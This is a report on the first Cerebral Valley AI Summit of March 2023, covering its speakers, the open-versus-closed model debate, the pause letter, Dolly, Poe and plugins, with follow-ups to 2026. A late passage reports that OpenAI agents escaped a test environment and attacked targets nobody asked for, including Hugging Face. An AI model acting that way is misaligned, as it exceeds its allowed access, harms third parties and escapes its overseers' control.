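# The first Cerebral Valley AI Summit, 30 March 2023: speakers, remarks and press coverage

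## How the summit came about and who spoke

The Cerebral Valley AI Summit is an invitation-only conference for people who found or invest in artificial intelligence companies. Eric Newcomer, a journalist with a newsletter on startups and venture capital, runs it with Max Child and James Wilsterman, the founders of Volley, which makes voice-controlled games. The first edition was a one-day event in San Francisco on Thursday, 30 March 2023, with room for about 200 people. The summit now takes place twice a year. Newcomer scheduled a London edition for 24 June 2026, and Newcomer's *Dario Amodei, Ali Ghodsi & Nikesh Arora to Speak* announces the eighth summit.

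### Hayes Valley in early 2023

"Cerebral Valley" began as a nickname for Hayes Valley, a small San Francisco neighbourhood just north of the Mission District. On 9 January 2023 Amber Yang, an investor at the venture fund Bloomberg Beta, tweeted that people were using the name because "all the AI communities and hacker houses are there". Hacker houses are shared homes where programmers live and work, and the biggest of them, Genesis House, reportedly had 21 bedrooms. Morris (2023) noted in *Silicon Valley is old news. Welcome to ‘Cerebral Valley’* that Yang later implied she had been half joking, but by then the name was catching on. Yang later appeared on the summit's investor panel. A community group separate from Newcomer's conference also took the name, and its founder, Ivan Porollo, told its story in Arize's *Exploring the Future of AI Community with Cerebral Valley Founder Ivan Porollo*.

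Newcomer's *Hello, From Cerebral Valley*, published the day before the summit, traces the rise in AI investment to the August 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures. OpenAI, until then fairly cautious about releases, opened its own image generator, DALL-E 2, to the public. In November it released the chatbot ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. Investors then put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI startups while most other startups struggled to raise anything.

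Newcomer's *Memo from San Francisco + Reading Roundup*, from a week before the event, shows how lopsided this was. Character.AI, a sixteen-month-old chatbot company without revenue, had just raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Good Eggs, a grocery delivery company, had accepted a valuation 94% below its last one. Silicon Valley Bank, where many startups kept their cash, had collapsed about two weeks earlier. Even among the enthusiasts, Newcomer found many investors sceptical of high prices for companies that earned nothing.

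On 14 March, sixteen days before the summit, OpenAI released GPT-4, the most powerful language model yet available to the public. (A language model is a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce new text.) Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, soon described it as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, the loosely defined point at which a machine matches people across most kinds of thinking. The pause letter, an open letter published in the week of the summit, asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

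A few terms came up in almost every session. A *foundation model* is a large AI model trained on broad data so that its makers or others can build many different products on it. GPT-4 is one. It was also a *closed model*, meaning that outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's own products or through an *API*, a programming interface that lets one company's software call another company's model, usually for a fee. People in the industry called a product built on someone else's model in this way a "wrapper", a slightly dismissive term. An *open model* is one whose weights, the numbers it has learned in training, anyone can download and run. Stable Diffusion was the obvious example in March 2023. Speakers mostly called such models "open source", even when the maker had kept back the training data or attached conditions to the licence. Training and running either kind takes *compute*, meaning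 processing power, mostly from graphics chips called GPUs.

### From a bachelor party to a full house

Newcomer was already going to California for his bachelor party. The guests included Child and Wilsterman, who had a big open office in the middle of Hayes Valley. *Cerebral Valley AI Summit 2* (Newcomer, 2023) says the two suggested holding a small event there, which would turn the weekend into a real business trip. The plan grew beyond a small event once Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and the investors Bucky Moore and Miles Grimshaw agreed to take part. Newcomer flew in on the Monday of the week before the summit, spent the weekend at Point Reyes with his friends, and opened the conference the following Thursday.

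Newcomer had run smaller events with Volley before, including a Jeopardy game for venture capitalists at the SXSW festival, but never a full-day one. His only staff member was his chief of staff, Riley Konsella, and Volley's Gaby Caliendo did the practical organising. He wrote in *Introducing the Cerebral Valley AI Summit* that self-driving cars and crypto had struck him as absurd, and that generative AI was the first Silicon Valley craze he had really believed in. He wanted to hold an industry event "while deals are getting done and excitement is red hot".

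Tickets cost $599, and guests had to apply for them. Newcomer promised to favour paying subscribers to his newsletter where he could. A full house would have brought in at most about $120,000, and less if any speakers attended free. So many investors applied that Newcomer, when announcing two more speakers, said he was "overwhelmed" by them, though he still encouraged founders and chief executives to apply. A week before the event he had no tickets left and was turning down emailed requests. He hired the SFJAZZ Center for the next edition, that November. Newcomer's *Announcing Cerebral Valley 2* listed standard tickets at $1,599 and founders' tickets at $299, which suggests he had learned which guests would pay more.

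Samsung Next, Samsung's investment arm, was the presenting sponsor. Newcomer's *What We Learned at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit* lists the other sponsors as Oracle's cloud business, the chipmaker NVIDIA, Greylock, Felicis, Lambda, Akash, Klarity, the Alexa Fund, Richmond Global, Bain Capital Ventures, M12, Rackhouse and Silicon Valley Bank. Most were venture investors. Oracle, NVIDIA, Lambda and Akash supplied computing power or the hardware for it, and so had an interest in reaching the founders at the summit who needed it. Regulators had seized Silicon Valley Bank less than three weeks before the summit.

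*A visit to Cerebral Valley*, a Verge newsletter by a reporter who spent the day there, supports the organiser's figure of 200 guests, describing the crowd as "a couple hundred leaders from the AI industry". Space was tight, with few places to negotiate privately, and Newcomer spent part of the day "shushing some very rich people".

### The programme

The first announcement named the chief executives of Stability AI, Runway, Adept and Quora, the president of Jasper, and two investors. Newcomer added others as the date approached. The table lists the sessions by speaker rather than in running order, and uses descriptive labels instead of official titles.

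| Session | Speakers | Interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI and the pause letter | Emad Mostaque (Stability AI) | Eric Newcomer |
| AI and human health | Deep Nishar (General Catalyst) | Eric Newcomer |
| Building on other companies' models | Adam D'Angelo (Quora), Harrison Chase (LangChain) | Miles Grimshaw (Benchmark) |
| Open source and its business | Amjad Masad (Replit), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) | Eric Newcomer |
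| AI for office work | David Luan (Adept), Saam Motamedi (Greylock) | Eric Newcomer |
| What had changed in AI | Daniela Amodei (Anthropic), Hema Raghavan (Kumo) | Konstantine Buhler (Sequoia) |
| Open source at Databricks | Ali Ghodsi (Databricks) | John Curtius (Cedar) |
| Generative AI products | Shane Orlick (Jasper), Cristóbal Valenzuela (Runway) | Caryn Marooney (Coatue) |
| Investor panel | Leigh Marie Braswell (Founders Fund), Bucky Moore (Kleiner Perkins), Amber Yang (Bloomberg Beta) | Eric Newcomer |
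| Early-stage founders | Lisha Li (Rosebud), Caroline Zhang (Knowtex), Chun Jiang (Monterey AI), Medha Basu (Defog) | Max Child |
| Early-stage founders | Yasmin Dunsky (Wild Moose), Emily Dorsey (Pyq), Lydia Ding (Code Complete) | James Wilsterman |
| Announced, appearance unconfirmed | Keith Peiris (Tome) | Max Child |

One of the founder panels opened the day. Parr, who attended, recalls in *Takeaways on the Future of AI from Cerebral Valley, Shoptalk and More* that the first panel had three women who had come through Y Combinator, a training and funding programme for startups. That was probably Wilsterman's panel, which had three people on it. The longer conversations lasted about half an hour. The recording of Masad and Delangue in Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023) lasts 33 minutes, and Ghodsi's lasts 21.

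Peiris may well have spoken, but the only evidence that he was on the programme is Newcomer's notice, the day before the summit, that Peiris would speak with Child. A week after the summit, Newcomer listed the recordings then available, and Peiris was not among them. His absence proves little, because the list was incomplete. It also lacked Amodei's session, which Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023) released as an episode on 7 April, and Ghodsi's, which it released a day later.

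The companies on stage held quite different positions in the young market. Anthropic, an AI safety and research company, made the closed model Claude and was OpenAI's nearest rival among startups. Adept was training a model to use office software the way a person does, for example to fill in spreadsheets or sales records. Luan, its chief executive, had worked at OpenAI and Google.

On the open side, Stability AI was known for Stable Diffusion and had raised about $100 million the year before. Newcomer, its interviewer, was unsure how it would make money and wondered in *Cerebral Valley Double Feature* whether it was "just a really hyped AI consulting company". Runway, which made tools for generating images and video, had helped create Stable Diffusion and had quarrelled in public with Stability AI. Hugging Face ran the main site where developers share open models. Databricks, a much larger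 company that stores and analyses other firms' data, had released an open language model, Dolly, the week before.

Most of the others built on models or helped people do so. Replit offered a programming environment and had that week announced a partnership with Google to compete with Microsoft's GitHub. LangChain was an open-source framework for building applications around language models, and OpenAI's new ChatGPT plugins threatened to compete with it. Quora, the question-and-answer site, had a new app called Poe that let people chat with several companies' models. Jasper sold software that wrote marketing copy, and Kumo sold software that made predictions from a business's own data. Tome, Peiris's company, had raised $43 million the previous week. The podcast listing *#129 Tome, AI Storytelling Tool Backed by Lightspeed, Coatue, Greylock* describes a tool that generates whole presentations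 from simple prompts.

For a good part of the day, people who fund AI companies interviewed people who run them, which affects how much weight the answers can bear. Of the eleven confirmed sessions, Newcomer led five, Volley's founders two and venture investors four. Motamedi appeared beside Luan as a major investor in Adept, and his firm, Greylock, also sponsored the event. No reporter from another outlet interviewed anyone, whereas Newcomer brought in three in November. Newcomer did ask some hard questions, including one to Luan about the founders who had left Adept. During Grimshaw's session, he also asked D'Angelo from the audience what would become of Poe if OpenAI simply dominated.

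### Who was missing

Apparently, no OpenAI employee spoke at the March summit. None appears as a speaker in Newcomer's announcements, the sessions he published or the accounts of people who were there. His first announcement pointed readers to a speaker list on the summit's website, but the summit's programme page is for the November 2023 edition. This isn't proof, but Newcomer promoted his speakers in one newsletter after another and would very likely have mentioned one from the company everybody was discussing.

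Several people at the summit had ties to OpenAI. D'Angelo sat on its board while running Poe, which relied on models from OpenAI and its competitors, and The Verge noted that he readily acknowledged the conflict of interest. Luan had been an early OpenAI employee and a vice-president there. Amodei had been its vice-president of safety and policy before she helped to found Anthropic, according to Stanford eCorner (2024). She was the only leader of a major closed-model laboratory who spoke at the summit.

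Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were absent from the sessions too, although Microsoft and Amazon had put money into the event through their venture funds, M12 and the Alexa Fund. Attendees hardly mentioned Meta or Amazon, according to The Verge, but OpenAI came up constantly. Parr remembered the day as one long discussion of whether OpenAI left room for anybody else. Most of the people discussing this had companies or investments that depended on the answer being yes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared briefly at the speakers' dinner for the November edition, though he is not on that programme.

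## Open and closed models, and the call for a pause

The day after the summit, Newcomer wrote of a "brewing AI war" between closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and a scattered group of open-source ones. In a reflection that Newcomer quoted, Charles Hudson, an investor at Precursor, said the split went deeper than business models. He called it "fundamental and philosophical", a difference over how people wanted AI deployed and governed. According to The Verge, the panellists generally agreed that open models would win in the long run, which is unsurprising because the programme included Stability AI, Hugging Face, Databricks, Replit and LangChain.

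### What openness was supposed to fix

The speakers had several different problems in mind when they argued for open models, and releasing the weights would not solve all of them.

Delangue argued that the public and regulators need to understand how AI systems work in order to correct their flaws and biases. If companies build the technology "behind closed doors", Delangue told Newcomer, the result is a narrative "completely disconnected from reality". Open weights would help, because anyone who has them can test a model as often as they like, examine its inner workings, and be sure that the maker has not changed it. But Delangue's request on stage for "more transparency into training sets" was for disclosure, which open weights don't provide, since they don't come with a record of the books and photographs used in training. A company could publish that record, or show it to a regulator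 in confidence, and still keep the weights to itself.

Delangue also named the concentration of power as "the main concern", and Ghodsi shared it. "Do we want a world in which there's five companies" with these models, Ghodsi asked, adding that the technology should be "in everybody's hands". Disclosure would help much less with this problem. A hospital or a small startup can't do much with a full account of how OpenAI trained GPT-4, because it can't afford to repeat the training. With a copy of the weights, it could run the model without anyone's permission. But open weights spread the use of a model more than the ability to make the next one. Whoever pays for the training still decides what to release, and can stop releasing weights.

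Mostaque made the more practical argument that companies need open models in their own cloud because "you can't send your private, regulated data to black boxes". The Verge reported a similar example from a founder at the summit: a co-founder who had worked at Meta was not allowed to use Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, there. The worry is reasonable, but "black box" covers two separate problems. The first is that the customer can't see where the data goes. Private hosting solves this for open models, and also for closed ones if the maker agrees to install them on machines the customer controls. The second is that nobody can fully explain why a model gives the answer it does, and that is true wherever the model runs. Open weights still have an advantage for private data, because the customer doesn't have to get the maker's agreement or trust its promises.

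Delangue had some evidence of demand. He said 15,000 companies used Hugging Face's platform and 3,000 of them paid for premium features. A fifth is a high share for a service that companies can use for free. But the figures came from the company's own chief executive, and they count companies, so a firm trying out one small model counts the same as a bank running hundreds.

### Dolly

On 24 March, six days before Ghodsi went on stage, Databricks announced Dolly, an example of what a company could do with open models. Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023) explained in *Hello Dolly* that they took a two-year-old language model from the research group EleutherAI and trained it a little further on example questions and answers, a step known as instruction tuning. The model had 6 billion parameters, or individual weights, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020.

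The examples came from Alpaca, a Stanford project that had recently tuned LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, in the same way. Before tuning, EleutherAI's model tended to continue a text instead of following the instructions in it. When asked for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, it produced biographical notes and a warning against writing love letters to dead people. Dolly did write a letter, but it wasn't very good, and its narrator recalls never wanting to see Poe again. When asked for five science fiction books, Dolly listed *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice. Conover and colleagues were fairly frank about these flaws. They emphasized the improvement in following instructions rather than the quality of the text, and they offered sample answers instead of test scores.

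Ghodsi said in VentureBeat's *Databricks debuts ChatGPT-like Dolly* (2023) that "with 30 bucks, one server and three hours" the company could teach Dolly to interact at a human level. Databricks' own post gave the time as 30 minutes. These figures cover only the tuning. EleutherAI had already paid to train the underlying model, which was the expensive part, and Conover and colleagues noted that Meta had used more than 80,000 GPU-hours on each LLaMA model. Dolly was therefore good evidence that a company could cheaply adapt a model somebody else had given away, but poor evidence that it could cheaply have something like GPT-4.

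Dolly's training data also raised a licensing problem. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) regretted that Databricks had reused Alpaca's 52,000 "license-encumbered" training samples. Alpaca's makers had derived these from GPT-3, so a model presented as an example of open AI had been trained on a closed model's output. On stage Ghodsi said that over 1,000 customers were already using Dolly, six days after its release. He apparently didn't say what counted as use, and the licence makes it likely that most were experimenting. Databricks also had a commercial reason to encourage them, since it had published the recipe as a notebook to run on its own paid platform.

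Databricks fixed the licensing problem within two weeks of the summit. For Dolly 2.0 it used a newer EleutherAI model with 12 billion parameters and, according to Willison, recruited 5,000 employees to help write 15,000 questions and answers by hand. It released these under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, including commercially. According to VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0*, the company described the collection as the first open, human-written one of its kind.

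Conover and colleagues had argued that most users would be "best served long term by directly owning their models". Databricks went further in that direction when it bought the model-training startup MosaicML later in 2023, but Ghodsi has since "abandoned his in-house model ambitions", according to Newcomer's *Dario Amodei, Ali Ghodsi & Nikesh Arora to Speak at Our 8th*. He is increasingly in the business of "commoditizing model companies", or treating their models as interchangeable supplies. Open models have done better than Databricks' own efforts. The strongest ones in late 2026 come from China and trail the best closed models by some months. Ghodsi's hope of wider access has largely come true, though much of that access comes from Chinese laboratories rather than Databricks.

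### The case for keeping models closed

Daniela Amodei was the natural person to defend closed models at the summit, and may have done so. Newcomer released her session as a 32-minute recording without a transcript, and the one-sentence description covers only why it was an exciting time to be in AI and what had changed. OpenAI and Anthropic set out their reasons for keeping models closed in two documents that same month. The account below is based on those documents, not on remarks made on stage.

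OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's exam results in detail but leaves out its size, its hardware, the compute used to train it, and how OpenAI assembled the data. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", but didn't say which reason applied to which detail. That makes the safety argument hard to assess, since some of the missing information, such as the hardware, would probably be more useful to a competitor like Google than to a terrorist. OpenAI did publish a long account of the model's risks. It also promised independent audits and said it would share further technical details with outside parties of its choosing, who could advise it on how much to reveal.

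Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March, argues that some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic concluded that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, and that it therefore had to build them. It recognized that this could speed up the race it was worried about. To limit the damage, it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, and released it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

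Anthropic was writing there about research findings, but the reasoning extends easily to weights. A company can change or withdraw a model it offers through an API, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Ghodsi gave a premise for this argument at the summit when he predicted that AI would make everyone 10 to 100 times more productive, including people who do "bad, malicious things". If that is right, releasing models to everyone gives them to those people too. Ghodsi's answer was to build AI tools for defence. That is enough only if defenders can keep up with attackers, which Ghodsi seems to have assumed.

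### The pause letter

The letter everyone at the summit was discussing, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It is dated 22 March, but the press took it up a week later. By 29 March, Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) also listed Mostaque and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, among the signatories. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures. Some of the early ones were false because the letter had leaked on social media before the institute was ready to check signatures.

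"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a public, verifiable halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. Governments would set up regulators, track large stocks of compute and make companies liable for harm. Work on existing models could continue. The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and argued that this point had come.

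The open letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The day after the summit, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run as a measure. This was sensible, but OpenAI had just declined to publish that number for GPT-4, so nobody outside the company could have confidently set the limit at GPT-4's level, let alone checked who was above it. A verifiable pause would have required some of the disclosure that Delangue was asking for.

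Critics outside the summit also objected to the letter. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, whom Kahn quoted, called a moratorium "a terrible idea." He said only governments could enforce one, and thought it would be bad for competition if they did. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said the letter fed the hype about AI, and that the real harms came from the concentration of power and damage to the information people rely on. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was meant to restrain. A spokesperson for Anthropic was noncommittal, saying it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate" ways of making AI safer.

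### Reactions in the room

Mostaque was the most prominent speaker to have signed the letter. Mostaque said more advanced models could be an "existential threat" to society and could overturn democracy. Mostaque had "no problem with private models" but objected mainly to secrecy, arguing that OpenAI had a technology it said "could wipe us out" and that there was "zero transparency or governance". When Mostaque asked the audience whether anybody wanted to build something that could kill everyone, no hands went up.

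Newcomer found Mostaque's signature surprising because he had helped start the generative AI craze. Signing probably did Stability AI little harm. The institute's staff said their request concerned "a very small pool of actors" able to train models beyond GPT-4, and Stability AI, known for an image generator, was not obviously one of them. A pause would have held up OpenAI while Stability AI carried on. Mostaque may still have been sincere, and according to The Verge the point of signing was to send a message. But the demand for governance is in some tension with Stability AI's practice of releasing open models, since the maker of an open model has little control over what people do with it after they download it.

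Ghodsi thought it was too late to pause. Other countries and other people would keep working on AI whatever the rules were, and the benefits for healthcare, housing and education were too great to give up. The Future of Life Institute replied to this kind of objection the next day, saying that six months is too short for anyone to catch up and that nobody wins by being first to a system they can't control. That is a decent reply for a six-month pause, but the letter asked for *at least* six months, and the institute admitted that the safety measures it wanted would take longer. Ghodsi's objection would be much harder to answer if the pause lasted years. The spread of open models, which Ghodsi was encouraging, would also strengthen the objection, because every good base model given away saves the next laboratory part of the work.

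Bucky Moore of Kleiner Perkins said that a six-month pause "seems destructive", while accepting that there were "serious problems in front of us". Other speakers were more interested in Elon Musk, who had signed the call for a pause. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was its largest early donor, but left its board in 2018 and became a critic. Musk's foundation was an important funder of the Future of Life Institute, and the press was reporting that Musk planned to compete with OpenAI. "I hear he wants to build his own model," Ghodsi said. D'Angelo, who was on OpenAI's board and so not neutral either, spoke more carefully of "a variety of different motivations". The rumour was correct, and Musk now runs an AI company, xAI. Even if Musk had a bad motive, a pause could still have been a good idea, and more than a thousand other people had signed.

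The Verge's reporter noticed that people were much more frightened in private than on stage. One founder joked that "we're going to be dead" by the time OpenAI reached GPT-10, and the room laughed nervously. Another said over lunch, apparently in earnest, that he was savouring the time before AI killed him. It's hard to tell from a few anecdotes how common such fears were. Newcomer's anonymous survey would have been better evidence. It asked readers whether they supported the pause, when they expected artificial general intelligence and whether language models were overhyped, but Newcomer apparently never published the results.

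### General AI and copyright

Ghodsi argued that artificial general intelligence had already arrived. Others on stage would not say how long it might take, and the term had no agreed definition. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, but solved only 3 of 45 hard programming problems and ranked in the bottom 5% on a competitive programming site. It also invented facts and could not learn from experience. Ghodsi's claim was defensible if general AI means a system that can attempt almost any task put to it in words, but it was wrong in March 2023 under the usual definition, which requires human-level ability.

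The speakers had few answers on copyright. Getty Images, the photo agency, was suing Stability AI for allegedly training on its photographs without a licence. Mostaque would not discuss the case, except to say he had hired "the person who wrote the book on fair use" to lead the defence. Cristóbal Valenzuela of Runway said, "I don't think anyone has the answer right now." Several people favoured letting artists and others opt out of training. Nobody seems to have pointed out that copyright gives companies a strong reason to resist the openness about training data that Delangue wanted, since disclosing their sources could help copyright holders sue them.

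Getty's British case, to which the American doctrine of fair use did not apply, ended mostly in Stability AI's favour. In November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs, because its weights do not store them. Getty won only a narrow trademark point about images that reproduced its watermark. It had dropped its claim about the training itself during the trial, so the judge did not rule on the question that worried people at the summit.

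### The call to slow down returns

On 12 September 2026, Daniela Amodei's brother Dario, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer by helping to build the next generation of models, and that a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, Delangue's company.

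Amodei was not reviving the 2023 proposal. A pause made "little sense back then", Amodei wrote, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Amodei compared studying them for safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to pausing for research on the models. It is weaker against the other half of the 2023 plan, because governments could have used the six months to set up regulators and auditors however primitive the models were.

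The new proposal would let training continue but give companies time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm it. Anthropic committed to the first step, which was to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman endorsed the plan within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk also agreed. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic had earlier called for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee had resigned days before the essay, saying that the leading laboratories were "gambling with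 our lives".

Embedded evaluators would address part of Mostaque's complaint about secrecy without anyone releasing weights, but they would do little about Ghodsi's objection that others will carry on regardless. Amodei recognises this difficulty, so the plan ends with a global agreement, which is also its hardest step. Chinese open models are only months behind, so a slowdown confined to democratic countries could use up much of those countries' lead.

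Suspicion about motives has returned as well, this time directed at Amodei. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In 2023 people suspected Musk of wanting a pause to catch up, whereas a company in the lead might want one to stay there. Karpf mainly objected to letting the industry regulate itself at all. The 2023 letter had taken much the same view, stating that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

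## Competition with OpenAI, computing power and money

Adam D'Angelo of Quora sat on OpenAI's board, and Quora's app, Poe, also offered models from OpenAI's competitors. Newcomer asked from the audience what would happen to Poe if OpenAI kept its large lead. If OpenAI was "going to totally dominate everything", D'Angelo answered, according to Newcomer, "then I wouldn't be building."

That shows what D'Angelo believed, but people often build companies in markets that someone else later dominates. He gave better reasons too. He said GPT-4 was plainly in the lead in March 2023, but the field was moving too fast for anyone to know who would lead later. The Verge reported that he also argued a variety of AI apps was "not in conflict with OpenAI having the best model". This is true of most apps. A travel agency can build on the best model available and still make its money from travel. It is less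 true of Poe, which sold a choice of models. If OpenAI's model were better than the others at everything, most people would have little reason to use Poe instead of ChatGPT.

### Poe as a web browser

D'Angelo wanted Poe "to be similar to a web browser". He said that people in the early days of the web thought Yahoo was the whole internet, but later saw websites as separate places and needed a browser to reach them. He expected AI to develop the same way, with most companies offering the public their own bot and Poe recommending the best one for each purpose. Quora was building an API to let other model makers add their bots. The Information, a technology news site, later wrote that D'Angelo hoped Poe would be the Netscape of AI. The comparison was unlucky because Microsoft ruined Netscape's business by giving away its own browser with Windows.

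The analogy also leaves out the cost of answering questions. A browser maker pays nothing when somebody visits a website, but Quora had to pay to use other companies' models. Some of those companies ran chat apps that competed with Poe, and they also set the prices Quora paid.

Poe grew, offering nearly two dozen models by June 2024, according to Lightspeed's *Highlights from #GenSF featuring Adam D'Angelo* (2024). *Bringing AI to the Masses* (D'Angelo and George, 2024), published on the website of a venture firm that had recently invested in Quora, still discussed a future of many models. D'Angelo was right that several companies would make models worth using. But most people use those models through the makers' own apps, and ChatGPT, the Yahoo in his analogy, is still far more popular than Poe.

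His position on OpenAI's board was harder to defend, because Quora bought from OpenAI, sold access to its rivals' models, and competed with ChatGPT for users. Newcomer noted, when announcing an interview with Reid Hoffman of Greylock, that Hoffman had left the board that month. Hoffman said he left to avoid conflicts with his firm's AI investments. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's Neuralink, had also left. By November 2023 only six directors remained.

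On 17 November four of the six directors, including D'Angelo, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Of the four, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Eleven days before the dismissal, OpenAI had announced customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build, much like a feature Poe already had. Some people therefore suspected that D'Angelo had acted for Quora's benefit, even though he had acknowledged the conflict of interest on stage. No good evidence for this has appeared, and a law firm's review in 2024 attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the board.

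### Plugins

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT a week before the summit. To make one, a company wrote a description of its API that the model could read. If a user then asked about flights, ChatGPT could automatically request current prices from a travel company's software and use them in its answer. Newcomer observed at the time that every few weeks OpenAI seemed to announce something that "leapfrogs a bunch of fast-moving startups and GPT-wrappers".

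LangChain was one of the startups OpenAI now competed with. Its framework could connect a model to search engines, databases and other tools, and OpenAI had begun offering some of this inside ChatGPT. LangChain's founder, Harrison Chase, replied that companies would want alternatives to OpenAI, including open models. "I strongly believe that people always want some optionality," he said. Chase had a good point, because plugins worked only inside ChatGPT, whereas a developer could use LangChain to build a separate product and change the model it used. His interviewer, Miles Grimshaw, was unlikely to press him on it. Grimshaw's firm, Benchmark, was an early investor in Quora, and within days of the summit LangChain announced that Benchmark was also investing in the company.

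OpenAI dropped plugins in April 2024. LangChain lasted longer, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in October 2025. Its founder's bet that customers would want a choice did well, partly because OpenAI failed to make plugins popular.

Adept's model was meant to click and type like an office worker. If ChatGPT could update a sales record directly through a plugin, a customer might not need a model that could find the right box on the screen. Newcomer asked David Luan about this on stage. Luan spoke about competition in general, saying Adept was more concerned than OpenAI with specific, practical uses. He said AI had reached its "industrialization age" and it was time to build factories. He also said some of Adept's founders had left because they wanted to do more basic research.

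A better technical answer would have been that plugins work only where somebody has built one, and many offices rely on old programs that have no usable API. A model that can use a screen can use those programs too. OpenAI and Anthropic both later built models that do this, so Luan had picked an important problem early.

Adept had raised more than $400 million by 23 June 2024, when the venture capital podcast 20VC (2024) released an interview with Luan. By the end of the month, Amazon had hired Luan, his remaining co-founders and much of the staff, and had licensed Adept's technology. Adept said that its original plan would have required it to focus heavily on raising money to train models. The cost of training seems to have ended Adept's independence, although Microsoft was an obvious threat to a company selling office software.

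### The cloud comparison

Bucky Moore of Kleiner Perkins gave the fullest argument that no single company would dominate AI. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers over the internet, once looked likely to dominate the cloud market, but Microsoft and Google became serious competitors because customers wanted more kinds of service than Amazon could provide. Moore expected the same in AI, where he thought the range of uses was "just so impossibly broad for any one company to cover".

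The comparison is useful, but Amazon is still the largest cloud provider. By analogy, OpenAI could have stayed well ahead for years while others built good businesses behind it, which is a more modest conclusion than many people in the room would have liked. Amazon's challengers were also two of the richest companies in the world and could lose money on the cloud for a long time. That made the comparison much more encouraging for Google than for a startup with enough cash for two years.

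Moore's second argument was that many companies compete with some part of Microsoft, or don't want a connection with GitHub, the site it owns where programmers store and share code. OpenAI's heavy dependence on Microsoft gave these companies a reason to look for another supplier, and The Verge reported that Anthropic was already winning such customers. But Moore said that competing with Microsoft would scare him "a little bit", because it could bundle AI with software that offices already used, as it had done to the disadvantage of Slack and Notion.

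Replit's partnership with Google fits the argument. Replit sold an AI coding assistant that competed with GitHub's Copilot. Google had computing power and language models but no comparable place where programmers worked. Under the deal, Replit would use Google's cloud and models, and Google's developers would get Replit's assistant. Newcomer quoted Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, arguing that Google should have bought Replit outright. Thompson called coding the most productive use of AI and wrote that "owning the IDE is essential" (an IDE is the program in which people write code).

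Thompson was right about coding, which became one of the biggest markets for AI, but Replit probably did better on its own. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, valued Replit at just above $1 billion in early 2023 and later reported that the company was shifting its focus from hobbyists to business customers. According to a16z's *Replit's CEO on Vibe Coding, Wealth Building* (2026), Replit had annual revenue of $250 million by April 2026, and Amjad Masad had turned down a $1 billion offer for the company. a16z is a venture firm that has invested in Replit, so it has an interest in the story. Hugging Face, whose founder shared Masad's session, has passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, as Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed on a16z's show.

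### Wrappers

Amber Yang of Bloomberg Beta defended the companies that others dismissed as wrappers. Yang said early AI startups needed researchers as founders because they had to build their own models, but now that anyone could rent a good model, people who were better at designing products could start AI companies too. In five to ten years, Yang said, customers would simply see "a really good product" that used AI, and whether it was a wrapper would be "less relevant".

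Many investors were less confident. Parr, who attended as the founder of an AI company, found venture capitalists excited about AI but mostly waiting to see which companies succeeded. Some feared platform risk, the chance that OpenAI would copy a product built on its models. The fear was reasonable because OpenAI could see which uses were popular and sell its own version without paying the API fee.

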